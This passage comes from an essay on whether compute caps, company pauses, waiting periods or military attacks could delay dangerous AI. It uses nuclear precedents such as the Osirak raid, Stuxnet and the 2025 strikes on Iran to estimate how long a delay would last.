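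*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing old and new ways of training small language models. The transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that trend continues up to the largest recent runs, the advantage there is enormous. But at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better methods may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20.

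Progress may thus have come mostly from a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought chips, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Most of the measured gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other improvements the researchers tested, which help equally at any size, together gave a factor of only 2.6. If methods improved by just that much in a decade under a ban, the 100,000-chip threshold would fall to about 38,000 chips instead of 2.

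That is too optimistic to plan on. The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so applying their results to the largest models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. They also left out the later stages of training and didn't test better data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. A ban would also give every secret project a strong reason to search for methods that excel on few chips, which nobody has had so far.

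A shortage of compute would also hinder research, because some ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and researchers who couldn't run large tests wouldn't know which. On balance, a cap on compute probably does slow research, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

One participant in an online discussion of Plan A, Kokotajlo's proposed agreement, would rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of chips and let research continue at whatever pace that allowed. This person guessed, without giving a calculation, that this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With the thousandfold shortfall used above, the guess is right if methods improve by 26% to 58% a year, or a factor of 10 to 100 per decade. Those rates are far below any in the table, so the scarcity of chips would have to slow the improvement of methods greatly.

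Another participant, assuming the same pace of progress, described how the plan could fail. In that scenario, governments dismantle the chip industry, but one country hides 100,000 chips. By 2040, that country's methods are 10 to 100 times better than in 2030, and it is a few years from automating AI research while everyone else is still negotiating over how to restart.

The draft treaty leaves declared chips in place, so a country could also break the treaty openly and start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the weaker arrangement because it lets people keep using existing AI, but it relies on other governments reacting quickly enough to stop a defector.

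### Six weeks that cost three days

A company can also slow down by itself. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*; passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down. He considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

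Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low, but even so, Anthropic would recover roughly 16 of every 17 days it gave up.

Anthropic recovers most of the lost time because it has delayed only one step and continued the rest. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving the training recipe with help from its existing models, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one planned for November. Staff can also keep improving the existing models. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, its own work would have been delayed by much closer to six weeks, though its competitors could still have continued.

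Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff to estimate how long such rules would postpone superintelligence. Lifland gives the project's own medians for two earlier milestones.

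| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A two-week wait for every model slows progress more than a single six-week delay. Each new system starts helping with research late, which makes its successor late too, so the lost time accumulates. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all depend on one group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", which is much more time than any of these waits would add.

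Anthropic's six-week delay served its purpose if the company used the time to make its next model much harder to steal, so it would be unfair to judge the decision only by the days it adds. One reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That may slow the company more than the delay does, because it leaves fewer people doing the research that lets a developer catch up.

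Other partial limits have the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to train models past a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Others could get those methods through theft or a leak. If a company broke the limit, or the limit ended, it could apply them all at once and return to near the old trend.

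Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because early delay is worthwhile unless the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. But a ban might postpone a dangerous system by much less time than the ban lasts. If governments capped compute for five years and research kept tripling efficiency each year, developers would come out of the ban with methods 243 times as efficient.

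### Bombed reactors and broken centrifuges

No state is known to have attacked another state's AI project to stop it from building a dangerous system, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied and which was not yet operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. By her account, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who had worked on the programme, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid. His claims about Iraq's weapons were often unreliable, so the numbers are doubtful, but Braut-Hegghammer also describes Iraq trying harder after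 the attack.

Nobody can convincingly estimate how many years the raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The reactor was subject to international inspection, and it is unclear whether Iraq could have used it to make a bomb without being caught. The Gulf War of 1991 and the intrusive inspections that followed did far more to end the programme than the raid did.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration believed it had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years, though other experts were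 sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's ability to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attack, and that Iran may have benefited by learning where it was vulnerable.

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as in late 2009. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it removed about two-thirds of them and accepted closer inspection. The deal didn't last long, but while it was in force it reduced Iran's capacity far more than the worm had.

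Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme again, this time openly, on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of its main sites on 22 June. Estimates of the delay varied widely:

- The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment was a few months.
- The Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
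- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

The people who made these estimates had different access to intelligence, and some had political reasons to favour a high figure. They were also estimating different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt an industry. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and inspectors could no longer confirm where it was.

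It is also hard to tell whether Iran tried harder afterwards, because it suspended cooperation with the inspectors within two weeks of the American strikes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, at the end of February 2026, and gave the nuclear programme as one of their reasons. They evidently didn't think the June attacks had delayed the programme enough.

Attacks don't always produce a bigger programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria isn't known to have built another. But Syria was poor, depended on outside help and was soon in a civil war, so it is a weak guide to how a rich state would respond.

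### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers can copy a finished model in minutes and keep it in several places, whereas nuclear programmes depend on material that takes years to produce and can't be copied. An attacker might therefore destroy a data centre but not the model, which matters most, and have no way of knowing that copies survived elsewhere.

The formula for bans also gives a rough estimate of the delay from an attack. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would make up the loss in about two years without replacing any of them if its methods improved threefold a year, or in one year at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. Epoch AI also estimates that a company can build a data centre of the largest size in about two years, and a developer with spare sites could resume some work much sooner. Scarcity might slow the recovery, but two years is a reasonable upper guess for the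 delay if the attack leaves the supply of new chips intact.

Some differences favour the attacker. Large data centres are conspicuous, whereas Iran had built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, so a war that interrupted it could delay everyone for longer. Such a war would also damage the attacker's economy and might kill a great many people.

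Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The record therefore lacks the most relevant case, an attack on a nuclear-armed country, and almost certainly understates the retaliation that would follow.

Backlash could also be more damaging with AI. After Osirak, Iraq moved from an inspected reactor to a secret programme. A government whose AI project had been attacked might likewise take control of its companies and scatter and hide its chips. Any later treaty would depend on finding those chips, so an attack that delayed the project by a year or two could make a lasting ban harder to negotiate and enforce. A government that relies on mutual sabotage to keep the peace, as MAIM's supporters propose, has to consider this as well as the risk of war.

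### How long the delay has to last

If human-level machine intelligence is far off, its opponents have time to count chips, build inspection equipment and persuade governments. Researchers may also use that time to work out how to make the machines safe before anyone can build them, which would make a ban unnecessary. But if they don't, a ban that starts early has to last longer.

Suppose a dangerous system is 3 years away and researchers will know how to make it safe in 13 years. Or suppose the system is 30 years away and the solution is 40 years away. In both cases, a government that knew the dates and could freeze all progress toward the system would need a halt of only ten years, as long as it began before the system arrived.

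Real governments know neither date, so they can't tell how much progress would be safe and have to keep a halt in place until the problem is solved. A halt that starts today must last 13 years in the first case and 40 in the second. Even if a research ban slowed the improvement in methods to tenfold a decade, the smallest group of chips that inspectors had to look for would shrink by a factor of 20 over 13 years and by 10,000 over 40.

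The government in the second case could instead prepare for 27 years and halt development for the last 13, but it would have to recognise when only 13 years were left. By then, there would also be many more chips to find, and much better methods would already be in circulation.

Attacks are even less suited to a long wait. If each attack delayed the work by two years, opponents would need six or seven to cover 13 years and 20 to cover 40, and the target would have more reason to hide and retaliate after each one. Decades of technical difficulty would give de Garis's Terrans time to arm, but they would have to keep fighting indefinitely because they want artilects never to exist.
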